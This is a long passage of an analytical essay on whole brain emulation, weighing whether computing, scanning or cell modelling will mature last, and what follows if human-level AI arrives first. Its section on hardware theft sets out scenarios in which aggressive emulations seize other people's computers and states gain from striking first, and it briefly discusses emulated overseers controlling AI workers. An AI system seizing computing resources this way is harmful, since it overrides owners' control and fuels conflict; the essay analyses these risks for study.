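So far we have assumed that emulations run where their owners put them. Eckersley and Sandberg are concerned with property in "CPU cycles", the working time of a computer's processors. If owners can reliably decide what their computers run, even an aggressive emulation has to buy or rent its hardware. Otherwise, it can take other people's hardware and fill it with copies of itself. The science-fiction forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* mentions that one of the scenarios in their paper is titled "The Attacker Always Wins".

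Stealing computing power could enlarge the first project's workforce as much as a long delay in cell modelling would. If the world's data centres could run a million emulations and the project owned enough hardware for 1,000, stealing a tenth of the world's capacity would let it run 100,000 more, about a hundred times its original workforce. With computing prices halving every two years, the project would otherwise have to wait about 13 years to get a hundredfold increase for the same money. If computers were secure, it would have to rent that capacity from owners who could raise the price or refuse.

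Whoever steals the surplus benefits from it, and that may not be the project that made the discovery. A person with 200 copies out of a million could become the majority by breaking into other people's machines, so diversity offers little protection when security is bad. Scanning more people might even make things worse, because more of them might try this.

Order still matters because it affects how much a thief could gain by taking over other people's computers. If computing matures last and one emulation needs a billion-dollar machine, breaking into thousands of ordinary computers gains the thief almost nothing. On the roadmap's figure of 8,000 terabytes for a brain made of spiking neurons, one emulation would need the memory of 500,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each, and home internet connections would be far too slow to link them. The thief would have to take over large data centres,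 which are fewer and better guarded. If there is instead a surplus of computing power, enough to run a thousand copies per $1 million, the thief could run an army of copies on the computers of one badly guarded company.

Theft also changes the reasons for war. A bomb destroys a rival's factories, but a successful computer attack can erase the rival's emulations and leave the hardware intact for the attacker. Suppose that two states each have one unit of computing power and care only about how much they end up with. An attack succeeds with probability q, and an attacker that fails loses its own unit. If a state expects the other to attack with probability s, waiting leaves it with 1 − sq on average. Attacking first gives it 2q if it can capture the other's machines, but only q if it can merely destroy them. So it does better by attacking when

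q > 1/(2 + s) if it can capture the machines

q > 1/(1 + s) if it can only destroy them

A state that feels safe (s = 0) gains from capture whenever its attack is more likely than not to succeed, but it never gains from destruction. A state that is certain the other side will attack (s = 1) needs only a one-in-three chance of success to gain from capture, and a one-in-two chance to gain from destruction. Real governments care about more than hardware, and some would value a rival's destruction for its own sake. Still, the model shows why computing power that is easy to steal could turn a tense rivalry into a war. In 2015, Eckersley listed the incentive for groups of emulations to strike their competitors first as one of the main risks, and added that such attacks could escalate unexpectedly.

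It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Eckersley says that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every stage, but that nobody does because it is inconvenient. Cloud companies often encrypt data in transit but leave it unencrypted while their servers process it. He expects strong encryption to spread first to simple programs such as text messaging, since email and maps need to do more with the data. An emulation would need even more processing, because the computer has to change a large part of the brain's state many times a second. The operator of an ordinary rented server could probably read, copy or alter an emulated person running on it.

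Emulated engineers would also change the contest between attackers and defenders. At a speed-up of 100, they could finish a month's work on a security flaw in about seven hours. That helps defenders if they have emulations too. But if only one project has them, it can find flaws faster than human programmers can repair them, and a repair does nothing until other people install it. Security might therefore be worst during the leading project's first few months with emulations, when its relative advantage in research is also largest.

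Defenders can disconnect their computers, an advantage that fast thinking can't remove. Customers notice when a data centre stops doing their work, and its staff can then unplug it. A thief would need to take small amounts of computing power from many places, or finish before anyone reacted. But physical custody also helps governments that want to seize computers from their own citizens. Eckersley makes a similar point about military drones. Designers can build in a shutdown code, but an operator with physical access could short a fuse or block the antenna with foil. Requiring several people's keys before a template runs would stop one dishonest employee, but it might not stop soldiers who had taken over the building, and thieves could steal the keys.

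Thieves might want the emulations as much as the computers. Gizmodo also reports Sandberg's concern that people could make bootleg copies of digital minds. The size of a brain model would slow them down at first. Copying 8,000 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second takes 74 days, and a careful owner should notice. An insider could instead load the model onto about 270 disk drives of 30 terabytes each, which would fit in a van. The cell models might be far smaller than a model of any one brain, since they describe types of cell rather than each cell. If cell modelling comes last, the most valuable secret may therefore also be the easiest to copy.

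### Should the research be open?

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open science and open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. If computers are secure, openness makes it harder for one group to monopolize emulation. Rivals can see each other's progress, which reduces the fear of a surprise, and more people can look for errors in the software. If computers are insecure, thieves can also learn from the published work how to use the machines they steal.

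Publication helps most if cell modelling matures last, which is also the case where Hanson most fears a secret insight. A published discovery then lets everyone with a scan and a computer start at once, so 50 archives could become 50 independent populations within months. If scanning matures last, competitors still have to build the machines after the designs are published, and the leader may stay ahead for years.

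That is also the case in which people have the strongest reason to stop publishing. The field is fairly open today. Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, released the material behind their 2025 report, including 24 datasets with 2,086 data points. But nobody can yet use such data to run a profitable emulation. A laboratory could follow open methods for 20 years, find the missing cell models, and keep that one result to itself. It might then be further ahead than if the whole field had been secretive, because it would have benefited from everyone else's publications.

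Openness may also conflict with the paper's preference for an early arrival. If it denies large investors the ownership that Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to want, they may not invest, and emulation may come later, when computers are cheaper. Public funding could replace private investment, but governments that pay for strategically important research often want to keep it secret. Eckersley saw a similar trade-off in AI. He thought private development at large companies risked concentrating power in a small group, and that opening it up might help, but only if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

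Another objection is that published brain research could help people build brain-inspired AI before anyone has an emulation. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI research very much. An emulation could be built without understanding the algorithms that neurons carry out together. This is a good reply for research on scanning and the mechanics of single cells, but a weaker one for research on how synapses change during learning, which an emulation needs and an AI company might want. *Superintelligence 18*, a later session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, asks whether the first emulation will need little knowledge of how the brain computes or will use it heavily. The more of this knowledge it needs, the more an open project would reveal to AI developers.

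Open publication would also shorten a careful leader's lead, and Salamon's plan depends on having a four-year lead to spend on safety work. Whether that is a loss depends on who would have been leading, and outsiders can rarely judge a secret project's intentions. This is a reason to prefer openness unless the dangers of misuse are severe.

Publishing the software that runs emulations while keeping scans of people private could avoid much of the danger. Once somebody has published a working scan, anyone with enough hardware can run that person for any purpose, and the person can never take it back. Scans of animals and small pieces of tissue don't raise this problem, and researchers can use them to test nearly all of the methods. A policy of open software and private human scans would keep most of what Eckersley and Sandberg wanted, but it would still rely on each archive to keep its computers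 secure.

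## Which technology looks likely to come last, as of late 2026?

Computing power is the closest of the three to ready, but how close depends on how much detail an emulation needs. The 2008 roadmap's spiking-neuron model needs 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second once the arithmetic is corrected, and its more detailed electrophysiology model needs 10<sup>22</sup>.

The table compares both with a data centre of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, a size that AI companies have been building since 2024. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $26,000 in 2025. The dates assume that a dollar buys 41% more arithmetic and 9% more memory each year, the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found. The $1 billion threshold is the largest computing budget in Sandberg's model.

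| | Spiking neurons | Electrophysiology |
|---|---|---|
| Processing in the data centre, as a share of the need | 1,000% | 1% |
| Memory in the data centre, as a share of the need | 100% | 80% |
| Cost today of enough chips for the processing | $260 million | $260 billion |
| Cost today of enough chips for the memory | $2.6 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Processing falls to $1 billion | Already has | About 2041 |
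| Memory falls to $1 billion | About 2036 | About 2039 |

Memory is therefore the tighter limit for spiking neurons, and processing for electrophysiology.

Recent estimates agree better on memory than on processing. For a mouse brain, Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* and the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Schons also led, both give one to two terabytes of memory, but the essay gives 50 to 100 times as many operations a second. For a human brain made of the simplest model neurons, the essay gives 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes and about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, which Schons thinks would take 20,000 graphics chips. The report names memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammals.

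Reading the memory also takes time. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass through its 80 gigabytes takes about 24 milliseconds. The roadmap's spiking model updates every connection once a millisecond. If a chip had to read a full memory of synapse data at every step, it would run about 24 times slower than a living brain, however fast its arithmetic was. Software can recover some of this loss by skipping the synapses of neurons that aren't firing.

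Communication between chips also limits speed. According to Schons, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120th of normal speed, mainly because the links between chips couldn't carry messages fast enough. The researchers had already reduced the load by giving each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They also had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation was a test of hardware, and it suggests that a rich sponsor could run a slow human emulation at the spiking level today if somebody supplied the model.

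### Scanning

The largest complete wiring map by number of neurons appeared in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. They credit a decade-long partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus, while The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that building the map itself took about four years. Laboratories have imaged larger volumes of mouse and human brain, but people have checked only a small part of the software's tracing.

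| Tissue | Volume, cubic millimetres | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole worm | 0.002 | 302 | About ten maps of individual worms |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | 0.08 | 100,000 | Imaged several times, checking unfinished |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 0.05–0.08 for the brain | 166,000 | Complete and checked |
| Mouse, piece of visual cortex | 1 | 120,000 | Traced by software, a small fraction checked |
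| Human, piece of temporal cortex | 1 | 16,000 | 104 neurons fully checked |

The figure for the fly brain's volume comes from dividing the volume of a mouse brain, about 500 cubic millimetres, by the ratio between the two. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, gives that ratio as 6,500, while *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives it as 10,000.

More than 150 scientists worked on the piece of mouse cortex for seven years, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. They cut it into 25,000 layers and produced 1.6 petabytes of data. A whole mouse brain is 500 times larger than that piece, and a human brain is over a million times larger.

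The next step is a Harvard-led project to image ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, centred on the hippocampus, which is important for memory (NIH, *BRAIN CONNECTS*, 2024). The images may exceed tens of petabytes. Google Research, a partner, says the project is one of 11 in a $150 million programme and wants to learn from it whether the methods could map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, the programme aims to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

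The expected cost of mapping a whole mouse brain has fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging the brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Google has since released PATHFINDER, tracing software that cuts human checking about 80-fold. If that saving holds for a whole brain, checking would cost $90–260 million. Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the same essay he puts it in the low hundreds of millions, which fits Wellcome's imaging costs better.

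Cutting the cost of a mouse brain map to $100 million would probably require a cheaper imaging method, such as expansion microscopy. Technicians infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells and enlarges it up to twenty times. An ordinary light microscope can then show details that once required an electron microscope, and dyes can mark particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one line of work has reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex. Another has imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at lower resolution. A $100 million mouse map would need a single system with both that resolution and that speed.

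For a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse figures by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each one after that. That factor is roughly the ratio of neurons, but imaging costs depend more on volume, and a human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. Imaging a human brain in five years would take 60,000 of Wellcome's electron microscopes, at a cost of $600–900 billion. Storage is less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes for a human brain and report compression of up to 128-fold. At $10 a terabyte, that would cut the storage cost from $20–28 billion to about $200 million, provided the compression kept everything the cell models need.

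Human checking remains a serious obstacle at the scale of a human brain. Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of one person's checking, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 working years and a human brain more than seven million. A company could hire enough people to check a mouse brain, but a human brain would require software so accurate that its output needed almost no checking.

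Past prices are a poor guide to when that will happen. Tracing the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so the price halved roughly every five years. At that rate, an 80-fold saving would have taken over 30 years, but PATHFINDER cut checking 80-fold in one step.

### Why the worm's wiring diagram was not enough

Forty years of work on *C. elegans* show that cheaper maps alone won't produce an emulation. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has.

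The 1986 diagram listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical junctions between neurons and 2,000 connections to muscles. The worm was still hard to model, partly because the diagram didn't give the strength of a synapse or how a neuron's voltage responds to a signal. Many of the worm's neurons seem to send smoothly varying signals instead of the all-or-nothing spikes common in larger animals, so modellers couldn't just use a standard model of a spiking neuron. To measure a worm neuron's electrical properties directly, a researcher has to cut through the animal's tough outer layer and hold it still. Even then, the researcher can record only one cell or a few at a time. Modellers have had to fill many of the gaps with values from other species.

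Some signals also travel outside the wiring. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift from one cell to another without a synapse, and researchers have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Randi and colleagues (2023), as described by Zanichelli and colleagues, used light to activate neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict and that even a perfect map of the synapses would have missed.

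The diagram also combined images of five worms of different ages and both sexes. Later work found that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A model built from the diagram and fitted to recordings from other worms therefore mixes several nervous systems.

The recordings are also poor. The best capture about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes, because the animal twists as it crawls and software loses track of the cells. Researchers began activating the worm's neurons with light, which lets them test cause and effect, only in 2005. Funding was split among laboratories with different specialities, and nobody was responsible for the complete set of measurements.

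Recent models still leave much to be done. BAAIWorm (2024) simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in electrical detail, inside a virtual body that senses its surroundings and crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its developers checked five of the simulated neurons against electrical recordings. They also compared the correlations between pairs of neurons with those in a living worm and found a mean squared error of 0.076, which is a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. But they had adjusted the synapses to reproduce observed activity, so the match is partly a result of the fitting, and it covers one kind of behaviour.

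Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The study's scaling results imply that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, and the resulting model would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

Nobody has built a convincing digital worm, and sceptics often ask how anyone can then hope to emulate a larger brain. Schons answers that the worm's movements and odd neurons make it harder to record than some animals with many more cells. That is true, but the worm's small size should have made nearly everything else easier. The history of attempts to emulate it suggests that emulation can take a very long time after the wiring diagram is finished if nobody measures the cells.

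### Flies, fish and mice

Fly models based on wiring alone have got further. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of about 140,000 neurons from the map of an adult female fly's brain. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and whether a synapse excites or inhibits is inferred from the brain images. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding and matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. They also used the model to identify a circuit for grooming. But they kept most of the simulated brain silent so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model doesn't include learning or hunger.

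A second group, Lappalainen and colleagues, modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the map and trained the cells' unknown properties until the network could detect motion. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of later claims about flies, credits this model with matching real recordings across dozens of experiments. The model is probably the best evidence that modellers can infer how cells behave from their wiring when they also know what the circuit is for. Vision suits this approach because its task is easy to state, whereas nobody can state as clearly what the circuits behind a person's character are supposed to compute.

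Larval zebrafish offer the best chance to test such methods on a whole brain, because they are transparent enough for researchers to watch most of their neurons at once. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to various scenes, then scanned the same brain. Januszewski and Jain report that a preliminary version of the combined data is now public, but the fully checked wiring map is not yet available. Existing fish models mostly cover single circuits. One predicted how the fish's brain holds its eyes in position, and another, with a virtual body, reproduced how the fish swims along with a moving scene.

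Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. Schons's examples include a model of a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons, while the whole brain has 70 million. Microscopes can now record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. Recording all 70 million 200 times a second would take about 700 times that data rate. The rate has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, the gap would close in about 40 years, but light can't reach most of the brain from outside, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of mammals to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future.

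Emulating a person will therefore depend on inferring what each cell does from a scan of dead tissue, using rules learned in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this strategy, but Schons calls it speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

### The fly that was not uploaded

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, while neurons flickered on a display beside it. If the claim were true, cell modelling would be much further along than the fish and mouse work suggests.

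Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is far more modest. The company connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual fly body that other researchers had built. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the software activates taste neurons in the brain model and lets activity spread for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk forward". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

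Eon's engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual activity in the video, which they call "decorative", had little effect on behaviour. They also write that the result doesn't prove wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the simulated body produced most of the impressive behavior in Eon's video. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video, so the video can't show whether the brain model was working properly.

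Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. Her team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, thinks a randomly wired network might do as well as Eon's. Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, while Eon describes hand-chosen links to trained controllers, but in both systems a realistic walk could come from the trained part.

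Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, responded to the episode by calling for agreed definitions and measures of success. A useful control would be to shuffle the connections in the brain model and see whether the fly still behaves normally. If it does, the wiring contributes little to the behaviour.

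The claim barely changes the 2024 estimate of cell modelling. Shiu's original model is better evidence than the video, because it predicted the activity of particular neurons and other laboratories can check those predictions in living flies.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers in this field disagree about which data matter most. The concern that wiring might not be enough goes back at least to a 2013 commentary by the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann, described in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. E11 Bio, by contrast, argued in 2024 that the cost of checking traces had to fall massively before mouse maps could become routine. Schons reports that many experts now expect to solve that problem soon, and expects the shortage of activity recordings to last longer.

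*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* calls experimental data the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. That judgement rules out computing as the bottleneck but leaves open whether scanning or cell modelling will come last, because both depend on experimental data. Wiring maps come from scanning, while recordings of living neurons belong to cell modelling because they mostly serve to work out how cells behave. However, if emulating a person turned out to require recordings of most of that person's own living neurons, those recordings would count as part of the scan, and scanning would be last by a wide margin.

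The sharpest disagreement is about flies. Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with under a million neurons in three to eight years, given enough money. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that much of the fly neuroscience community thought a true upload was probably decades away. The reason it gives is that measuring cells is slow work. A fly has thousands of cell types, and a researcher has to guide a glass electrode into a living neuron to learn how each type responds. Schons's estimate depends on replacing much of this work with large, standard datasets. Both could be right, since a model that predicts most of a fly's activity would satisfy Schons but might still fail as a copy of one particular fly.

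For humans, Schons's optimistic estimate is the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, though he allows for an extra 20 to 50 years and ten times the cost. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* similarly suggests a few decades. Schons's estimate is for a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, and copying a particular person would be harder. His budget also assumes that scanning gets cheaper, because the first human map alone would cost about $100 billion at the current prices he gives.

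### What AI speeds up

AI has helped scanning most, because software can learn from examples how to trace neurons through images. In WAMC's *University of Vermont receives federal grant for advanced brain imaging research* (2026), Davi Bock, who leads a new $19 million imaging project, says that microscopes and AI processing have become good enough in the last five years to use on many kinds of tissue, including lungs and tumours. That gives people outside brain research a reason to pay for better scanning. Bock also says that "we're still far away from understanding" the brain itself.

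The next improvement in tracing will save less. In Wellcome's estimate, checking was at least 96% of the cost of a mouse map. After an 80-fold reduction, it would be between a quarter and a little over half of the remaining cost. Eliminating checking entirely would then roughly halve the price at most, and further savings would have to come from cutting, staining and imaging the tissue.

AI also helps with cell modelling, though less directly. Modern software can adjust millions of unknown properties until a model matches its data, as Lappalainen's group did with the fly's visual system. But if two sets of properties fit the same recordings equally well, someone has to stimulate the neurons to find out which is right, however good the software is. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across the whole process, because much of the work is handling living or preserved tissue, and chemistry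 and physics determine how long that takes. AI that could run laboratories at great scale might change this, but if it arrived before emulation, it would change much else too.

AI companies pay for faster chips, so AI is speeding up computing as well as scanning. It is speeding up cell modelling less, which makes cell modelling more likely to come last.

### The likeliest order

Computing will probably not be last. In the main version of Sandberg's 2014 model, it came last in 56% of the runs that reached emulation, but the model capped each project's spending on computers at $1 billion. A government that pays $100 billion to map a human brain can spend far more than $1 billion on computers. The processing needed for an electrophysiology model costs $260 billion today and would cost $100 billion by about 2028, so such a government could probably afford the computer long before it had the scan.

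Computing could still come last if emulations had to track the cell's chemistry. Emulation at the roadmap's metabolism level needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, which even $100 billion wouldn't buy until about 2048. A $1 billion budget would buy enough processing power around 2061, but not enough memory until around 2092.

Choosing between scanning and cell modelling is harder, but there are reasons to expect cell modelling to finish last. A human scan is extremely expensive, but money can buy most of what it needs, and its costs have recently fallen fast. Nobody knows how much money it would take to produce working cell models, and work on the worm shows that they can take decades even after the wiring is known. A first human scan might also reveal that the cell models fail on human neurons, or that the technicians left out an essential label.

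The best argument that scanning will come last is that sponsors may not spend $100 billion on a human scan until researchers have emulated a mouse. Human scanning would then be the last to mature, even though cell modelling would have caused most of the delay.

Cell modelling looks most likely to come last. Its probability is, very roughly, a little over half, compared with about a third for scanning and about a tenth for computing. The computing estimate is the firmest, though it assumes that the coarser levels of detail are enough for emulation. A single good result in fish could make scanning more likely than cell modelling to come last.

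Cell modelling could also come last without leaving much spare computing power. If it matured in 2045 and emulations needed the electrophysiology level, the chips for one copy would still cost about $600 million at the rates in the table, mostly because of memory. A sponsor with $10 billion could run about 17 copies. The public might get little warning, but the first project would not have a large workforce of emulated engineers. Running thousands of copies would require a much longer delay, a cheaper way to store synapses, or software that needs far less hardware.

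The most informative test would use the zebrafish data. Researchers could learn the rules linking structure to activity from several fish, build a model of a new fish from its scan alone, and compare the model's predictions with withheld recordings, including responses to activating single neurons. The model should do much better than one with shuffled wiring, and ideally almost as well as one recording of the fish predicts another. If it did, and the same method then worked on a piece of mouse cortex, scanning would become the most likely technology to come last. If models failed even with complete wiring and many molecular labels, cell modelling would clearly be the most likely. If they succeeded only after researchers added the chemistry inside each cell, computing would again be a serious candidate.

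## Does the order still matter if human-level AI comes first?

The arguments about order mostly assume that emulations are the first machines able to do human work. Hanson said his 2008 scenario assumed this, and Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that *The Age of Em* does too. In the book, nobody develops better AI before the emulation economy has settled down, even though emulated engineers could be working on it.

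If human-level AI comes first, the leading emulation project has no monopoly on copyable workers. In Shulman's scenario, the leader could copy its engineers while its rivals had to hire humans. Once every large company can copy AI engineers, a thousand emulated engineers give the leader little advantage.

### How soon emulation could follow AI

The most detailed treatment is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by djbinder, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong. The memo is about whether emulations could arrive early enough to make it less dangerous to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Without help from superintelligence, djbinder expects human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and then perhaps only for a few seconds of brain activity. Human-level AI, djbinder thinks, will probably take five to ten years. The philosopher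 Bradford Saad once thought emulations might help to align AI (give it aims that people would endorse), but he is now pessimistic, partly because emulation seems very unlikely to arrive in time.

Cell modelling requires rules for how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds or seconds, which djbinder thinks researchers can probably work out. The rules for how synapses change over hours and days are harder to discover, because microscopes that can resolve a synapse's structure in detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can follow the same synapses in an intact brain for a week.

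Small errors in the slower rules could matter a great deal. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, but antidepressants, lack of sleep and single genetic differences can affect mood, memory or ways of thinking. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore talk sensibly at first but gradually become a different person.

Even human-level AI would have to wait for the laboratory work, for which the memo gives these times:

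| Step | Months | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the cell rules | 3–12 | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Emulate a mouse | 2–4 | Every failed attempt means another scan and more tests |
| Scan a human | 2–4 | Preparing and imaging the tissue |

Each step mostly depends on the one before, so their durations add up to 7 to 20 months. In the memo's text, six months is described as very optimistic and more than a year as realistic, but the summary gives several years. The longer estimate seems safer, because nobody has yet emulated even a worm, and a cautious team might want to emulate a monkey before destroying a person's brain.

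Scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 light microscopes and cost perhaps $4 billion, far less than Schons's $100 billion. The $4 billion figure assumes that engineers can combine the fast optics of one existing system with the tissue expansion of another. A three-month scan would take about 64,000 microscopes, and the world makes only a few hundred comparable ones a year. Even with AI to plan the work, a project would have trouble hiding that many orders.

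### If AI researchers solve cell modelling

Suppose a company has human-level AI and the equivalent of a million NVIDIA H100 chips, about 1% of the world total that djbinder expects by the end of 2027. Its AI researchers could try to derive the cell rules by simulating the chemistry inside synapses. By the memo's estimates, 10,000 such simulations would take the company's chips between four days and 14 months. Each simulation shows every molecule at every moment, so it might replace 10 to 100 laboratory experiments.

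Nobody knows how many simulations would be enough, and programmers haven't yet adapted the existing software to these chips. The researchers would also need at least one batch of real neurons to check their results. But they could do most of the work in a data centre the company had built for AI, with nothing to alert outsiders. This is the case Hanson fears most, a private breakthrough in cell modelling when computers are already plentiful.

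The first emulations would still be few. The memo estimates that each emulation needs about 20,000 H100 chips, or 10,000 to 40,000 depending on how compactly engineers can store its synapses. At 20,000 chips each, the company could run 50 emulations, and all the world's AI chips could run 5,000. The 20,000 figure assumes that engineers can leave out many of the weakest synapses, an assumption nobody has tested in a detailed brain model.

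The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so running 50 emulations would displace 62,500 to 125,000 AI workers. In the older scenarios, spare computing capacity was dangerous because copies of people were the best use for it. If AI does the same work for less, a company that wants power will give its chips to AI.

The company might still want emulations for jobs in which it doesn't trust AI. Fifty copies of one loyal officer could oversee a large force of AI workers, and a ruler with such copies would depend less on human officers who might refuse an order. In that case, it would still matter whom the company scanned.

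Emulation would arrive suddenly only if a usable human scan already existed. According to the memo, it is very unlikely that anyone will scan a whole human brain before human-level AI arrives. An old scan might also lack essential information. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a proposed crash programme, includes an argument that a scan must record the densities of many membrane proteins, probably including dozens that affect how neurons process information. But the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of cell, each recognisable by its shape. If he is right, an old scan of the wiring might be enough. Otherwise, the company would have to label and scan a new brain, and the orders for microscopes would give outsiders some months of warning.

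### Would emulations be worth running?

At $2 an hour for each chip, an emulation costs about $40,000 an hour to run. The memo puts the emulation's maximum speed at about five times that of a living brain, so the equivalent of an hour of human thinking costs $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed. A senior human professional costs about $200 an hour.

These prices could fall a long way. Carlsmith estimates that matching a brain's abilities takes about a thousandth of the processing that the memo's detailed brain model needs. If engineers could cut all of an emulation's costs to a thousandth, including memory, it would cost $40 an hour, less than the professional. They might do this by training a smaller artificial network to imitate the emulation. But to check that the imitation stayed the same person for years, they might have to run the original emulation for years too.

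The memo's doubts about competition with AI are more convincing. The brain evolved under limits that don't apply to engineers, and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful copy keeps these inefficiencies, while AI developers can look for any design that works.

The speed limit also weakens earlier arguments about fast emulations. The chips in the memo's model must finish calculating each 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity and exchange the results before starting on the next. The neuron calculations alone take about 11 microseconds. At five times normal speed the chips have 20 microseconds for each step, but at ten times they have only 10, which is too few. At five times normal speed, Salamon's careful project would get 20 years of thinking from its four-year lead, instead of the 4,000 it would get at 1,000 times. Specially built hardware or simpler neuron models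 could raise the limit, but a 1,000-fold speed-up no longer looks achievable just by spending more on chips.

The memo disputes that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI, which supporters might give as a reason to use them even if AI is cheaper. Developers can already see more of what happens inside language models than inside people, and they will have put far more effort into testing AI than into testing emulations. A flawed emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect one might behave badly in circumstances that no human has faced. djbinder also expects language models and interviews with living people to provide most of the answer to what people value.

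This comparison assumes that AI testing works. If it doesn't, developers may know a great deal about an AI's internal workings and still not know its goals. Overseers with a familiar kind of mind would then be worth paying for, but living humans have such minds too, and at the memo's prices they are 40 to 200 times cheaper than emulations. Emulated overseers would be worth the extra cost only if the job needed many copies of one rare expert or faster decisions than people can make.

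The memo attracted little debate. One commenter, Seth Herd, agreed that emulation was unlikely to help with the risk from AI and was a bad investment, and complained mainly that the post had not explained how AI had helped to write it. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations of chip numbers and laboratory costs. According to the memo, they are rough and less polished than the main text, so the memo's estimates of chips per emulation are less certain than its broader argument that AI will be cheaper.

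### If governments halt AI development

According to djbinder, money spent on emulation before human-level AI would matter mainly if governments later halted AI development and used the time to develop emulations. The memo estimates what $100 million would achieve in that case. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months from the start of the halt. If the investment brings emulation forward by Δ months, the chance that it makes the difference between arriving before the collapse and after it is about

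hΔ × e<sup>−hT</sup>

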